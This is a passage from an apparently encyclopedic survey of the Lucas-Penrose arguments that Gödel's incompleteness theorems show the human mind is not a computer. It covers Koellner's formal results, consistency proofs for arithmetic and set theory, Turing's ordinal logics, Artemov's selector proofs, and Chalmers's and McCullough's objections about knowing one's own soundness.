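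No real person meets these conditions. Most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so nobody could read them. Koellner makes such strong assumptions to help Lucas and Penrose. If these axioms are not enough to prove that the idealised mathematician differs from every program, no weaker selection of them will be.

The logician William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. Anyone who accepts EAT's axioms therefore has to accept the disjunction, and in that sense Gödel was right. The harder question is whether EAT can also prove that no program matches the idealised mathematician. Koellner follows Reinhardt in separating three claims that are easy to confuse.

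| Claim | Is it compatible with EAT? | Who proved this |
|---|---|---|
| Some program matches her | Yes | Reinhardt |
| She can prove that some program matches her | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular program that she can prove matches her | No | Reinhardt |

The last two differ in the same way as knowing that one of a thousand lottery tickets will win and knowing which one will. To see why she cannot identify her own program, suppose she could. She can prove that if 0 = 1 were provable for her, it would be true. She can therefore prove that she never proves 0 = 1, and hence that the program never generates it, which means the corresponding system is consistent. But the program generates everything she can prove, so it would generate a statement of its own consistency, which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem.

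Lucas and Penrose need to show that no program matches a human mathematician. Koellner thinks they may have been misled by an argument showing only that there is no program she can know to match her. She might even have the text of the right program in front of her without knowing that it matches her. Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that, if such a program existed, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know whether it works correctly.

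Supposing that the idealised mathematician can always tell whether a system is consistent would not repair their argument, because it assumes the conclusion. She could then settle any P-sentence, a claim that some computation never halts, by adding it to PA as an axiom and judging whether the resulting system is consistent. If the claim is true, the system is sound and therefore consistent. If it is false, PA can prove that the computation halts, so the system is inconsistent. No algorithm can settle every P-sentence, so the supposed ability is already non-algorithmic. Koellner's example in 2018 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is equivalent to a P-sentence. Nobody then knew whether PA remained consistent with the hypothesis added.

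### A richer theory of truth

Gödel expected a clear proof that the mind is not a machine once someone had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. Penrose's second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* needs a concept of truth that applies to statements about truth, so the argument cannot be written in EAT. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore examines it in DTK, a system that extends a theory of truth by Feferman. In DTK, statements about truth can themselves be true, but the system distinguishes "determinate" statements, which are true or false, from ones like "this sentence is not true". All arithmetical statements count as determinate.

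DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's second argument is not valid in it. Koellner also shows that DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the idealised mathematician surpasses every program, nor can it prove or refute the claim that absolutely unsolvable problems exist. Adding stronger principles about absolute provability does not change these results, and he gives reasons to believe that other plausible theories of truth would not help.

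These results come close to a mathematical case for leaving the question open, but they concern particular sets of axioms. ZF can settle the Gödel sentence of PA, which PA itself cannot, and someone might likewise discover a principle about provability that settles Gödel's alternatives. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, reviewing a 2016 collection of papers on the disjunction, notes that Koellner also suggested that on some interpretations each alternative might be absolutely undecidable. That is a stronger claim, and the independence results do not establish it.

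Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, argue that DTK proves more than Koellner's results suggest once statements outside arithmetic are included. They show that if a formal system matches the idealised mathematician on every arithmetical statement, she can know some determinate non-arithmetical statement that it cannot derive, so no system matches her in everything. They add that this does not show she is superior, because their theorem also allows a system to prove arithmetical statements that she cannot. In that case she could not know that the system was consistent. Penrose gains little from this result because his argument is about P-sentences. These are arithmetical, and a program might still match her on all of them.

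### Is "absolutely provable" clear enough?

All these derivations treat the statements that the idealised mathematician can prove as a definite set. Avron thinks there is no such set. He accepts a purely mathematical relative of Gödel's disjunction: any definite set of arithmetical statements differs either from the set of all true ones or from the set of theorems of every formal system, because no formal system generates exactly the truths of arithmetic. Gödel's disjunction results from applying this to the set of "humanly demonstrable" statements, but we cannot determine mathematically whether that phrase picks out a set. Avron concludes that the disjunction is not a mathematically established fact.

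Avron's paper appeared in *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a 2020 special issue of the Polish journal *Studia Semiotyczne*. The issue's editor, Roman Kossak, groups Avron with three other contributors who discuss what the question about minds and machines means and how to formulate it. Boolos had raised a similar doubt in his introduction to Gödel's lecture, saying it was "certainly not obvious" what it means to say that even one person's mind is a finite machine.

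One difficulty is deciding whose mind to idealise. Gödel's mathematical abilities grew after the age of four, and what people learn from others affects what they can prove. Avron suspects that even an immortal Archimedes, working alone, might never have discovered Gödel's theorems. Gödel himself criticised Turing for overlooking that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". If we let the idealised mathematician learn, we must decide what she may learn and from whom. Avron thinks we should then compare her with a robot that also learns, rather than with a fixed program.

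It is equally unclear what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can have more confidence in a proof in PA than in one that uses all of set theory, and more in ordinary set theory than in axioms about enormous infinite sets. Which of these we allow in a proof affects which of Gödel's alternatives is true.

Predicative mathematics does not define a set by referring to a totality that already includes it. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently described formal systems that they claimed prove exactly the arithmetical statements that someone who accepts only predicative mathematics can prove. According to Feferman, such a person can prove each theorem of the system but cannot see that the system as a whole is correct. If he is right, a program can prove the same arithmetical statements as she can, and she cannot establish that the program is consistent. Avron, who regards predicative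 mathematics as the absolutely certain part of mathematics, accepts that this would make his own mathematical mind equivalent to a Turing machine, and says he does not feel insulted.

At the other extreme, Timothy Williamson argues, as Raatikainen reports, that there is no principled place to stop once we start extending what is provable in principle, and that every mathematical truth is provable. If so, no problem is absolutely unsolvable, and no program matches the idealised mathematician, because no program generates all the truths of arithmetic. Her superiority would follow from a generous definition of "provable", without any investigation of the brain. Stewart Shapiro, another contributor to the 2016 collection, doubts that any notion of idealised knowability is sharp and stable enough to support an argument against computationalism.

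Koellner's partial reply is that we can reason about absolute provability without first defining it, just as we can reason about truth from the rules it obeys. Anyone who rejects the disjunction must then say which axiom is wrong. Predicative mathematics and Williamson's generous standard support him, since the disjunction is true in both cases, though a different alternative holds in each. So even if vagueness prevents us from saying which alternative is true, the disjunction may still be true.

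This defends the disjunction as a consequence of certain assumptions, not as a fact about human beings, and Koellner doesn't claim otherwise. He is sceptical of the terms of the debate, which he compares to Kafka's castle, where we accept an implausible scenario and everything proceeds rationally from there. Avron adds that computationalism is a claim about real people and machines. He says he has never seen anyone explain how a conclusion about an immortal mathematician with unlimited time would apply to them.

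### Opinions that do not rest on Gödel's theorem

Raatikainen lists Feferman and Davis among the logicians who find the arguments against computationalism from Gödel's theorem flawed. Feferman still finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but not because of Penrose's argument. In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he suspected that other readers who shared this opinion would gain nothing from the argument either, and that readers who disagreed would quickly find a reason to dismiss it. If so, he said, Penrose's effort was largely wasted.

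Gödel's disjunction concerns whether some program could arrive at the same theorems as mathematicians, even by a different route. Feferman's point that mathematicians do not find proofs by mechanical search gives little reason to doubt that one could. He later made a similar distinction when he formulated a thesis that all the theorems mathematicians could ever prove are the theorems of some formal system. He noted that this could be true even if thought in general was not mechanical. In the same paper he offered considerations that might favour a partly mechanical account of mathematical thinking. He also called it hubris to think that mathematics alone could determine what the human mind can do.

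Davis held that Gödel's theorem cannot settle whether mathematical insight is algorithmic. A program can write down the Gödel sentence of any formal system, so constructing the sentence requires no special insight. Recognising that the system is consistent might require it, but Davis pointed out that several great logicians had proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

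## Whether we can see that a Gödel sentence is true

A Gödel sentence can be written as the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. In his 1990 commentary on Penrose, Davis described an algorithm that takes any consistent set of axioms and prints an equation that has no such solution, although the axioms do not prove this. Nobody could see that the equation has no solution just by looking at it. A mathematician who believes that it has none believes it because she thinks the axioms are consistent, so her supposed insight into the equation is a judgement about the axioms.

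When she says that G(F) is true, she may mean only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent. F itself proves this conditional, as we saw with PA. The conditional holds even for an inconsistent system, whose Gödel sentence is false, because the condition that the system is consistent is not met.

She may instead mean that G(F) is true, without the condition that F is consistent. A consistent F does not prove this, so she has gone beyond F. But her assertion can be no better supported than her belief that F is consistent, and how good the grounds for that belief are depends on the system. Boolos accepted that ZF's Gödel sentence is true if ZF is consistent, but denied that anyone could see that the sentence is true.

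### Arithmetic, set theory and very large sets

The case for consistency is strongest for PA. Its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers, and logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, so PA cannot prove that 0 = 1. We can turn this argument into a proof in ZF, although someone who seriously doubted PA would hardly trust ZF.

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that assumes much less. It uses the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and larger ordinals. Gentzen assigned an ordinal to each proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. But every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps, so PA contains no proof of a contradiction. The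 argument goes beyond PA only in assuming that descending sequences of ordinals below a limit called ε₀ always stop.

Davis called the methods for proving PA consistent unproblematic, and Boolos granted for the sake of argument that PA proves no falsehoods. Agreement is not quite universal. In 2011 Edward Nelson, who distrusted mathematicians' claims to see truths without proof, announced that he had derived a contradiction from arithmetic. Terence Tao found an error within days, and Nelson withdrew the claim. Still, a mathematician who flatly asserts G(PA) has about as much reason to do so as to assert anything else in mathematics. But she has not outdone every program, because a program that prints the theorems of ZF will also print G(PA).

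Nobody has a comparable proof for ZF. The known proofs of its consistency assume even larger infinite sets than ZF does, so they can't reassure anyone who doubts ZF. Boolos said that none of its axioms forces itself on us the way "x + 0 = x" does. He asked whether we can be certain that nobody will discover a million-page derivation of 0 = 1 in two hundred years, and suggested that we do not know we are better off than Gottlob Frege was in May 1902, a month before Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in his system.

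Frege had published a system meant as a foundation for arithmetic. It allowed any condition to define the set of all things that meet it. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. ZF avoids the contradiction because it lets a condition pick out members only from a set we already have.

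Other experts made mistakes like Frege's. The others on Davis's list of logicians whose systems failed were Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and J. Barkley Rosser, and he remarked that insight had not helped them. Their failures are good evidence that a set of axioms can look right to the person best placed to judge it and still be inconsistent.

The same history gives some support to ZF, though. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system nine years after the first volume appeared. Church published his system in 1932, and two of his students, Stephen Kleene and Rosser, had shown it to be inconsistent by 1935. Quine's 1940 system was found to be inconsistent in 1942. Other logicians have tended to find contradictions in new systems soon after examining them, whereas mathematicians have used ZF far more heavily for over a century without finding one. We therefore have better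 grounds for trusting ZF than Frege had for trusting his system, although this record provides little evidence about million-page proofs. Davis compared new axioms to new physical theories, which scientists accept gradually as the evidence for them grows, and this comparison seems right for ZF. We have good reason to believe G(ZF), but it is a mistake to call that belief an insight.

The case is weaker again for ZF with a measurable cardinal. A measurable cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove that anything has it. Any contradiction in ZF would also be a contradiction in the larger system, which might contain others. Boolos told a true story about two distinguished set theorists, whom he called J and M. J sent M a purported proof that the larger system was inconsistent, and M found the error on about page 39. Boolos said that M might have been reasonably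 confident of finding a mistake when he started, but did not know that there was one.

If M had been able to *see* that the system was consistent, he could have thrown the manuscript away unread. Finding the error showed him only that J's proof had failed, and another proof might still have succeeded. A set theorist who asserted the system's Gödel sentence that morning would have been betting, sensibly, that it was true.

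### From accepting a system to accepting its Gödel sentence

Penrose replied that these critics had misunderstood him. He claimed that anyone who accepts F as sound must also accept G(F), not that we can see the truth of G(F) for any F we are given. He regarded this step as being as good a way of deriving new truths from old ones as any other in mathematics. Because F's own rules do not include the step, he concluded that F cannot contain all the insights available to mathematicians.

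He also argued that their doubts would apply to ordinary proofs. Suppose a logician uses ZF to prove that some computation never halts, and believes the result because of the proof. She is relying on ZF not to prove falsehoods of this kind, which requires ZF to be consistent. If she is too cautious to accept G(ZF), she should be equally cautious about her own theorem. Penrose said he did not understand how anyone could find arguments within F more acceptable than the argument from F to G(F).

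This is a good reply to someone who trusts the whole of ZF but won't accept its Gödel sentence. However, a logician can trust a proof without trusting the whole system. PA has infinitely many axioms, since its principle of induction supplies one for each property that its language can express, but any single proof uses only finitely many of them. PA proves that each finite selection of its axioms is consistent, and ZF does the same for its own. So a logician who relies on a particular proof can prove, within the same system, that the axioms it uses are consistent. Accepting G(PA) is a further commitment, even if a reasonable one, because she must accept *all* the axioms of PA at once, and PA does not prove that they are consistent together.

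Penrose also described the insight misleadingly. He wrote that an algorithm cannot incorporate the principle that if F is sound, G(F) is true. But F can prove this principle when "sound" is replaced with "consistent". It just cannot prove G(F) without that condition.

Chalmers said in 1990 that we accept Gödel sentences because we have a "built-in faith" that our mathematical systems are consistent, and that it would not be hard to build the same faith into a machine. A programmer can do this by telling the program to work out the Gödel sentence of its current axioms and add it to them. If the program started with Frege's inconsistent axioms, it would add a falsehood, but a mathematician who trusted those axioms in 1901 would have made the same mistake.

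Penrose objected that we have then automated only the results of an insight. Someone had to understand that the new instruction yields only truths, and the improved program, like his system F*, has a Gödel sentence of its own. He wrote that the insight "can flee in a different guise" whenever we think we have captured it in an algorithm. This fairly describes what happens to any one program. It would distinguish people from programs if people could keep taking the step where every program had to stop.

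### Adding Gödel sentences into the infinite

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing investigated how far the repetition can go. If PA is F₀, then F₁ is F₀ plus its Gödel sentence, F₂ is F₁ plus its Gödel sentence, and so on. The axioms of all these systems together form a further system, F_ω. Adding its Gödel sentence gives F_ω+1, and there is a stage of this kind for every ordinal that a program can describe. If PA is sound, each properly constructed stage is also sound.

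The finite stages and F_ω are mechanical, but a difficulty arises at stage ω + 1. To write down a system's Gödel sentence, we need a program that lists its axioms, because the sentence is about what follows from the axioms as that program describes them. Many different programs list the axioms of F_ω, and *Ordinal Logics and Gödel Sentences* explains that the result at stage ω + 1 depends on which one we choose. Logicians call a program that describes the stages leading up to an ordinal a *notation* for that ordinal.

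Turing showed how much can depend on the choice. One of his examples was Fermat's last theorem, which was unproved at the time. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. In simplified form, his construction goes like this:

1. Write a program N that lists systems one after another. Before listing the *n*th system, N spends *n* steps searching for a counterexample to Fermat's theorem. If it has not found one, it lists F_n as usual.
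2. If N has found a counterexample, it lists a special system S instead. One of the axioms of S says that S is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, S is therefore inconsistent.
3. Combine all the systems on the list. If there is a counterexample, the combined system contains S and is inconsistent. PA can prove this conditional.
4. Now move up one stage by adding the statement that the combined system is consistent. The new system proves that there is no counterexample, which is Fermat's theorem.

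Taking Gödel's step just beyond the finite stages lets us derive Fermat's theorem, and the same method works for every true P-sentence. But if Fermat's theorem had been false, N would have listed S, and the statement we added would have been false too. We can be confident of that statement only if we know that N lists nothing but the ordinary stages, and to know this we must already know that Fermat's theorem is true. Turing said that his completeness theorem was "of no value" for this reason.

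No single notation yields every true P-sentence. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) points out that a notation for ω + 1 that did so would produce a consistent formal system that proved them all, which Gödel's theorem rules out. We need a new notation for each hard problem, and choosing the right one can be as hard as solving the problem.

In 1962 Feferman extended Turing's result from P-sentences to the whole of arithmetic. At each stage he added a principle stronger than consistency: for each formula separately, if the system proves that the formula holds of a number, then it does hold of that number. He showed that every truth of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage, if we choose the notation well. He also proved that there are endless paths through the notations along which all the truths of arithmetic appear. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that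 identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic, and that Feferman stressed how little we can learn from these results about what we can know.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) observes that the whole scheme becomes problematic for its intended use without a clear reason to choose one notation over another. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, describes Turing's results as equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to him.

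Turing proved that no algorithm can recognise all the notations. If there were one, we could use it to list every notation and lay the corresponding ordinals end to end. The resulting ordinal would be larger than any on the list, but our recipe for constructing it would itself be a notation, so it should have been on the list.

So a program that keeps adding Gödel sentences has to decide which notations to trust, and any mechanical method for doing this either misses some genuine notations or accepts some false ones, as N would have been if Fermat's theorem had failed. People manage well with ω + ω, ω × ω and even ε₀ because they understand the pattern, but a programmer who understands it can write it into a program. To do better than every program, people would have to recognise genuine notations without ever reaching a limit and without accepting false ones, and nothing in Turing's or Feferman's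 work suggests that they can.

Turing thought that mathematicians use "intuition" at these points, meaning spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning. He contrasted it with "ingenuity", the skill of finding a useful arrangement of steps, which a machine could replace by searching through all possible proofs. Intuition in this sense need not support Penrose's view. Turing added that intuitive judgements are often but "by no means invariably" correct, and an algorithm could still produce fallible judgements that people make without conscious reasoning.

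Turing was also cautious about the starting point. One of his sequences began with a version of the system in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. He thought it would be "most unsound" to make that sequence a foundation for reasoning about mathematics, because nobody knew whether all the system's theorems about numbers were true. Adding stages to the sequence does not remove that doubt.

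### Programs that nobody can check by reading

PA and ZF are unusually easy to assess because people wrote their axioms to be understood. But Penrose's argument also has to cover a simulation of a whole brain, and as Chalmers pointed out, the axioms and rules we extract from such a program may be as complicated as the program itself.

Someone who had only the text of the program would then have none of the grounds for trusting it that we have for trusting PA or ZF. She could not go through a short list of axioms and ask whether each was true of the whole numbers, because a number that records the strength of a connection between two simulated neurons is not a claim about arithmetic. Mathematicians would not have spent a century deriving theorems from the program. She could run it and check that it had not contradicted itself so far, but its consistency depends on everything it would ever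 print. Penrose is right that if she accepted the program as sound, she would have to accept its Gödel sentence, but she would have no reason to accept the program as sound.

*A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* (2025), published in the *Bulletin of Symbolic Logic*, develops this difficulty for Penrose's claim that we can outdo any algorithm for testing whether computations halt. A program is reliable, in the sense needed here, if every answer it gives about whether a program halts when run on its own number is correct, though it may sometimes give no answer. By the diagonal argument, for every reliable program P there is a program P* that never halts when run on its own number, and P gives no answer about it. We can say that P* never halts when run on its own number, so we seem to have done better than P.

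The comparison is unfair, because we have been told that P is reliable, while P has received nothing but the number of P*. In a fair contest, the person would also receive only a number. To use the diagonal argument, she would have to work out that it belonged to the counterpart of a reliable program. Recognising a counterpart is easy, since its text has a distinctive form. But no algorithm can recognise reliability in general:

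1. Suppose that a program S could correctly tell, for any program, whether it was reliable.
2. We could use S to build another program, X. Given a number, X checks whether it belongs to the counterpart of some program P and uses S to find out whether P is reliable. If so, X prints "never halts". In all other cases X runs for ever.
3. X gives verdicts only about counterparts of reliable programs, and these verdicts are always correct. So X is reliable.
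4. Now give X the number of its own counterpart, X*. Because X is reliable, X prints "never halts". But according to the diagonal argument, a reliable program gives no verdict about its own counterpart. This is a contradiction, so S cannot exist.

An algorithm could still recognise many reliable programs, as people can. But in an argument meant to show that people are not computers, nobody may assume that people can recognise all of them. The note calls this assumption begging the question, and acknowledges that the point is essentially Benacerraf's objection to Lucas. The objection shows that Penrose has given no reason to think people have this ability, though they may still have it.

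Penrose could answer that his argument needs people to recognise only the reliable program that mathematicians supposedly use, not every reliable program. The note replies, much as Chalmers does, that a mathematician's verdicts may come from a reliable program that she does not know to be reliable.

### A consistency proof for arithmetic within arithmetic

So far we have assumed that a system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that this is true only of one way of stating consistency, and that PA can prove its consistency in another, more faithful sense. He says the result dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument.

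His idea is easiest to follow with F_ω, the system that contains the Gödel sentences of all the finite stages. Any derivation in F_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some finite stage F_n. F_ω also has an axiom equivalent to the statement that F_n is consistent, so the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. We can prove within F_ω that this method works for every derivation, but F_ω still does not prove the single sentence "F_ω is consistent".

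Artemov does something similar for PA. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of PA can define truth for all arithmetical sentences. But for any fixed level of complexity, a formula can define truth for sentences up to that level. Given a derivation in PA, we find the level of its most complex line and choose the corresponding definition. PA can then prove that every line of the derivation is true according to this definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. A computable function can write out this proof for any derivation, and PA proves that the function always succeeds. Artemov calls the function together with the proof that it works a "selector proof".

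The usual consistency sentence says that no number is the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements, one for each number: 0 is not such a code, 1 is not such a code, and so on. He thinks the series expresses what David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, meant by consistency. PA proves that every statement in the series has a proof in PA. But PA cannot derive from this that they are all true, because the derivation would need the general principle that whatever PA proves is true, and PA does not prove that principle.

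The formal result by itself would not persuade anyone who doubted PA. Artemov describes a much simpler function that also meets the formal requirement. If a derivation does not end in 0 = 1, the function writes out a calculation that confirms this. If it does, the function uses the contradiction to prove whatever we want. PA proves that this function always succeeds, but it would also succeed in an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes this function by also requiring a convincing informal argument for consistency, which his own method has. But that argument relies on PA's induction axioms at every level of complexity, so someone who doubted PA would reject it too.

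The result does little damage to Penrose's argument either. Artemov does not dispute Gödel's theorem, and he shows that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so PA still does not prove G(PA). A mathematician who asserts G(PA) asserts something that a program confined to the theorems of PA will never print, and Penrose needs no more than that from the formal side. Artemov does refute the looser claim that a formal system can prove nothing useful about its own consistency. A program that reasons in PA can examine any derivation, including its own, and prove that the derivation does not end in a contradiction.

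The remaining gap is the step from a proof for each derivation to a single statement about all of them. Another program can take this step by adding G(PA) as an axiom, but selector proofs in PA do not show that doing so is safe. Artemov reports that PA has no selector proof of consistency for PA plus its own consistency sentence. Whether a program or a mathematician adopts the stronger system, the grounds for trusting it must therefore come from outside PA.

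## Whether we can know that our own reasoning is consistent

A mathematician can use ZF set theory to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. She cannot check all of her own reasoning from outside, because any method she used would be part of the reasoning she was checking. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments still require her to trust that her reasoning is consistent. Otherwise, learning that a program matched her reasoning would give her no reason to accept the program's Gödel sentence.

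According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas suggested in 1976 that we might have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, much as we assume that nature is uniform. But an assumption we cannot do without may still be false, and the arguments from Gödel's theorem require us to know that we are consistent.

### What follows from Lucas's premises

Benacerraf argues in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003), first published in 1967, that Gödel's theorem never refutes a philosophical view by itself. He says that it typically refutes a combination of views, and that we need further argument to decide which to give up. He also accuses Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. Neither a machine nor Lucas can derive the machine's Gödel sentence from the machine's axioms by its rules. Lucas may be able to prove the sentence informally, but Gödel's theorem does not establish whether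 a machine could do that too.

Suppose that "prove" means "establish by any means" throughout. Benacerraf's result is then, in outline, that the following cannot all be true of me and some particular program:

- I can prove that whatever I can prove is true.
- I can prove that the program prints only statements that I can prove.
- The program prints every arithmetical statement that I can prove.

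Three claims about me and a given program cannot all be true if my reasoning is consistent. The first is that I can prove my reasoning is consistent. The second is that I can prove the program prints exactly the statements I can prove, and the third is that it does print exactly those statements. The first two imply that I can prove the program's output is consistent. By the third, the program prints the statement that its own output is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent program that covers basic arithmetic can do this. Lucas rejects the third claim and concludes that no program matches me. I could equally reject the second, in which case I may be a program but cannot prove which one.

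In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), Stewart Shapiro adds that if an idealised version of me is a certain Turing machine, I cannot prove this with mathematical certainty, but I may have very good inductive evidence for it.

Such evidence would have to come from outside, for instance from brain science, rather than from introspection. Chalmers finds no contradiction in this, because the evidence adds something to the system it describes. Daryl McCullough, another critic Penrose replied to in 1996, points out that whether it does depends on what we take the system to represent. In *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995) he distinguishes a mathematician's inborn reasoning ability, the state of her brain at one moment, and the limit of everything she could ever come to know. A brain scan could add to the first two but not to the third, which already includes anything she might learn from scans.

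### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which is meant to work even if nobody can tell by inspecting a system whether it is sound. Chalmers complained that Penrose had buried it at the back of a long chapter, and he was the only one of the nine critics to discuss it in detail. Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F proves exactly what I could prove by any humanly accessible method. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. The argument, with the steps spelled out, is as follows:

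1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound too.
4. A sound system is consistent, so its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true. I have now shown that *if* I am F, then G(F′) is true.
5. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can prove, including the conclusion of step 4. F′ also has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
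6. But F′ is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove G(F′). Therefore I am not F.

The same reasoning applies to any other formal system, so no formal system matches me.

Chalmers thought this second argument much better than Penrose's first, which requires mathematicians to examine F and see that it is sound. In the second, I infer that F is sound from my own soundness and the supposition that I am F, without examining F. The larger system F′ ends up proving its own Gödel sentence. If it proved only the Gödel sentence of F, the result would be unremarkable.

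Chalmers's version supposes that I *know* I am F, so it rules out only my knowing this. He thought even that would threaten AI, because we could not discover which system we were by studying the brain. Penrose replied that he needs to suppose only that I *am* F, as in the steps above. If he is right, I could not be F even without knowing it, which rules out Benacerraf's alternative.

### A contradiction without any computers

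Chalmers at first found no obvious flaw in the argument, but he came to suspect the claim that I know I am sound. In discussions with McCullough, he learned how to derive a contradiction from this claim without supposing that any program matches me.

Consider a reasoner who knows PA and can talk about her own beliefs. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where she counts only her unassailable beliefs. Chalmers makes three assumptions about her:

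- If she can assert A, she can assert B(A).
- She can assert that if she believes A and also believes "if A then C", she believes C.
- She can assert that if she believes A, she believes B(A).

Finally, suppose that she can assert "not B(false)", where "false" stands for an absurdity such as 0 = 1. She believes whatever follows from her beliefs, so this amounts to asserting that they are consistent.

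Gödel's method of writing a formula's code into the formula itself produces a sentence G for which she can assert "G if and only if not B(G)". The method requires calculations with the codes of sentences, but no program has to be able to work out what she believes. She can now reason as follows:

1. If I believe G, I also believe "not B(G)", because I know that G implies it.
2. If I believe G, I also believe B(G), by the third assumption.
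3. So if I believe G, I believe a contradiction, and therefore an absurdity. In other words, B(G) implies B(false).
4. But I do not believe an absurdity. So I do not believe G.
5. "Not B(G)" is equivalent to G. So G is true.
6. I can now assert G, so by the first assumption I can also assert B(G).
7. By steps 3 and 6, B(false).

She has asserted both "B(false)" and "not B(false)". The derivation is a version of the proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, with belief in place of provability. Chalmers concluded that Penrose should have blamed his contradiction on the assumption that we know we are sound, rather than on the assumption that our reasoning is computable. He said that we may well be sound but cannot know it unassailably.

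McCullough gives a quicker version, using the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose believes it, it is false. So if all his unassailable beliefs are true, he does not believe it, which makes it true. Penrose can follow this reasoning himself. If he is also certain that all his unassailable beliefs are true, he will come to believe the sentence, and one of them will then be false. (In 1962 C. H. Whiteley had made a similar point against Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula".)

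Sentences that refer to themselves can look like a trick, so McCullough also describes an experiment. Probes in a woman's brain read her beliefs. When she silently answers a question, they light a lamp marked "yes" or one marked "no". The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' lamp light up?" If she believes that it will, the "yes" lamp lights up, and if she believes that it won't, the "no" lamp lights up, so she is wrong either way. She can avoid error only by forming no belief, in which case neither lamp lights up and the correct answer is "no". Thinking harder would not help her, because if she were certain that she never believed anything false, she could work out this answer, but believing it would make it false.

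In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by an argument whose central idea he credits to Gödel. An exact proof that we are consistent would use only part of our reasoning, and a machine could carry out that part. If the proof showed that all our reasoning was consistent, it would also show that this part was. The part would then have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent, and so would we. The argument assumes that we can formalise every exact proof and express "our consistency" as a formula. Krajewski doubts the second assumption. People who say they are consistent usually mean that they try to avoid contradictions or that their methods are reliable, and neither claim resembles a formula of arithmetic.

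The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz derives a similar limit on ordinary belief. If a program could list everything I believe, and my beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic, then I cannot believe that they are consistent with it. He calls such results "highly counterintuitive". I can still think it very probable that my beliefs are consistent, but Penrose needs certainty.

### Penrose's restriction to P-sentences

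In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, his 1996 reply, Penrose found it hard to accept that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods of proof, since the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. He thought the contradiction arose because Chalmers and McCullough let a reasoner judge any statement. Set theorists had met a similar problem when reasoning about the set of all sets. He avoided it by considering only P-sentences, which say that a particular computation never halts.

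He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. No program could do this, but the reasoner need not be a program. It can privately reflect that all its assertions are true without contradiction. The sentence G is about the reasoner's own beliefs and is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert it.

The example shows that one kind of self-trust is harmless, but Penrose's second argument needs more. The conclusion of step 4, "If I am F, then G(F′) is true", mentions what I can prove, so it is not a P-sentence either. If F has to match me only on P-sentences, F need not prove this conclusion, and step 5 fails. Step 3 also fails, because F′ could combine "I am F" with statements F proves that are not P-sentences, and we have assumed only that the P-sentences F proves are true. The philosopher Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds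 the same two gaps when he restricts the argument to arithmetical statements.

Krajewski's analysis helps explain why the restricted argument loses its advantage over the first. Suppose the P-sentences I can prove are exactly those that a program T prints. To assert the Gödel sentence for this list, I have to know that T is sound. Knowing that I am sound is not enough, because I may not know that T prints exactly the P-sentences I can prove.

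Penrose could extend his restriction to allow conditionals of the form "if I am F, then S", where S is a P-sentence. The argument would then succeed, but only if I could know with certainty that all my judgements of this kind were true. No program that could follow the argument could know this about itself without contradiction. A computationalist can therefore deny that I have this knowledge while accepting that the judgements are true.

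Without any restriction, the argument fails for a simpler reason. Stern shows that it relies on two principles: whatever I can prove is true, and whenever I have proved something, I can prove that it is provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these principles contradict each other in any system with a little arithmetic, if "provable" is a predicate that applies to all the system's sentences. Anything follows from contradictory principles, including that the mind *is* a computer. So the contradiction in step 6 is no evidence against the supposition in step 1.

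### Later attempts to repair the argument

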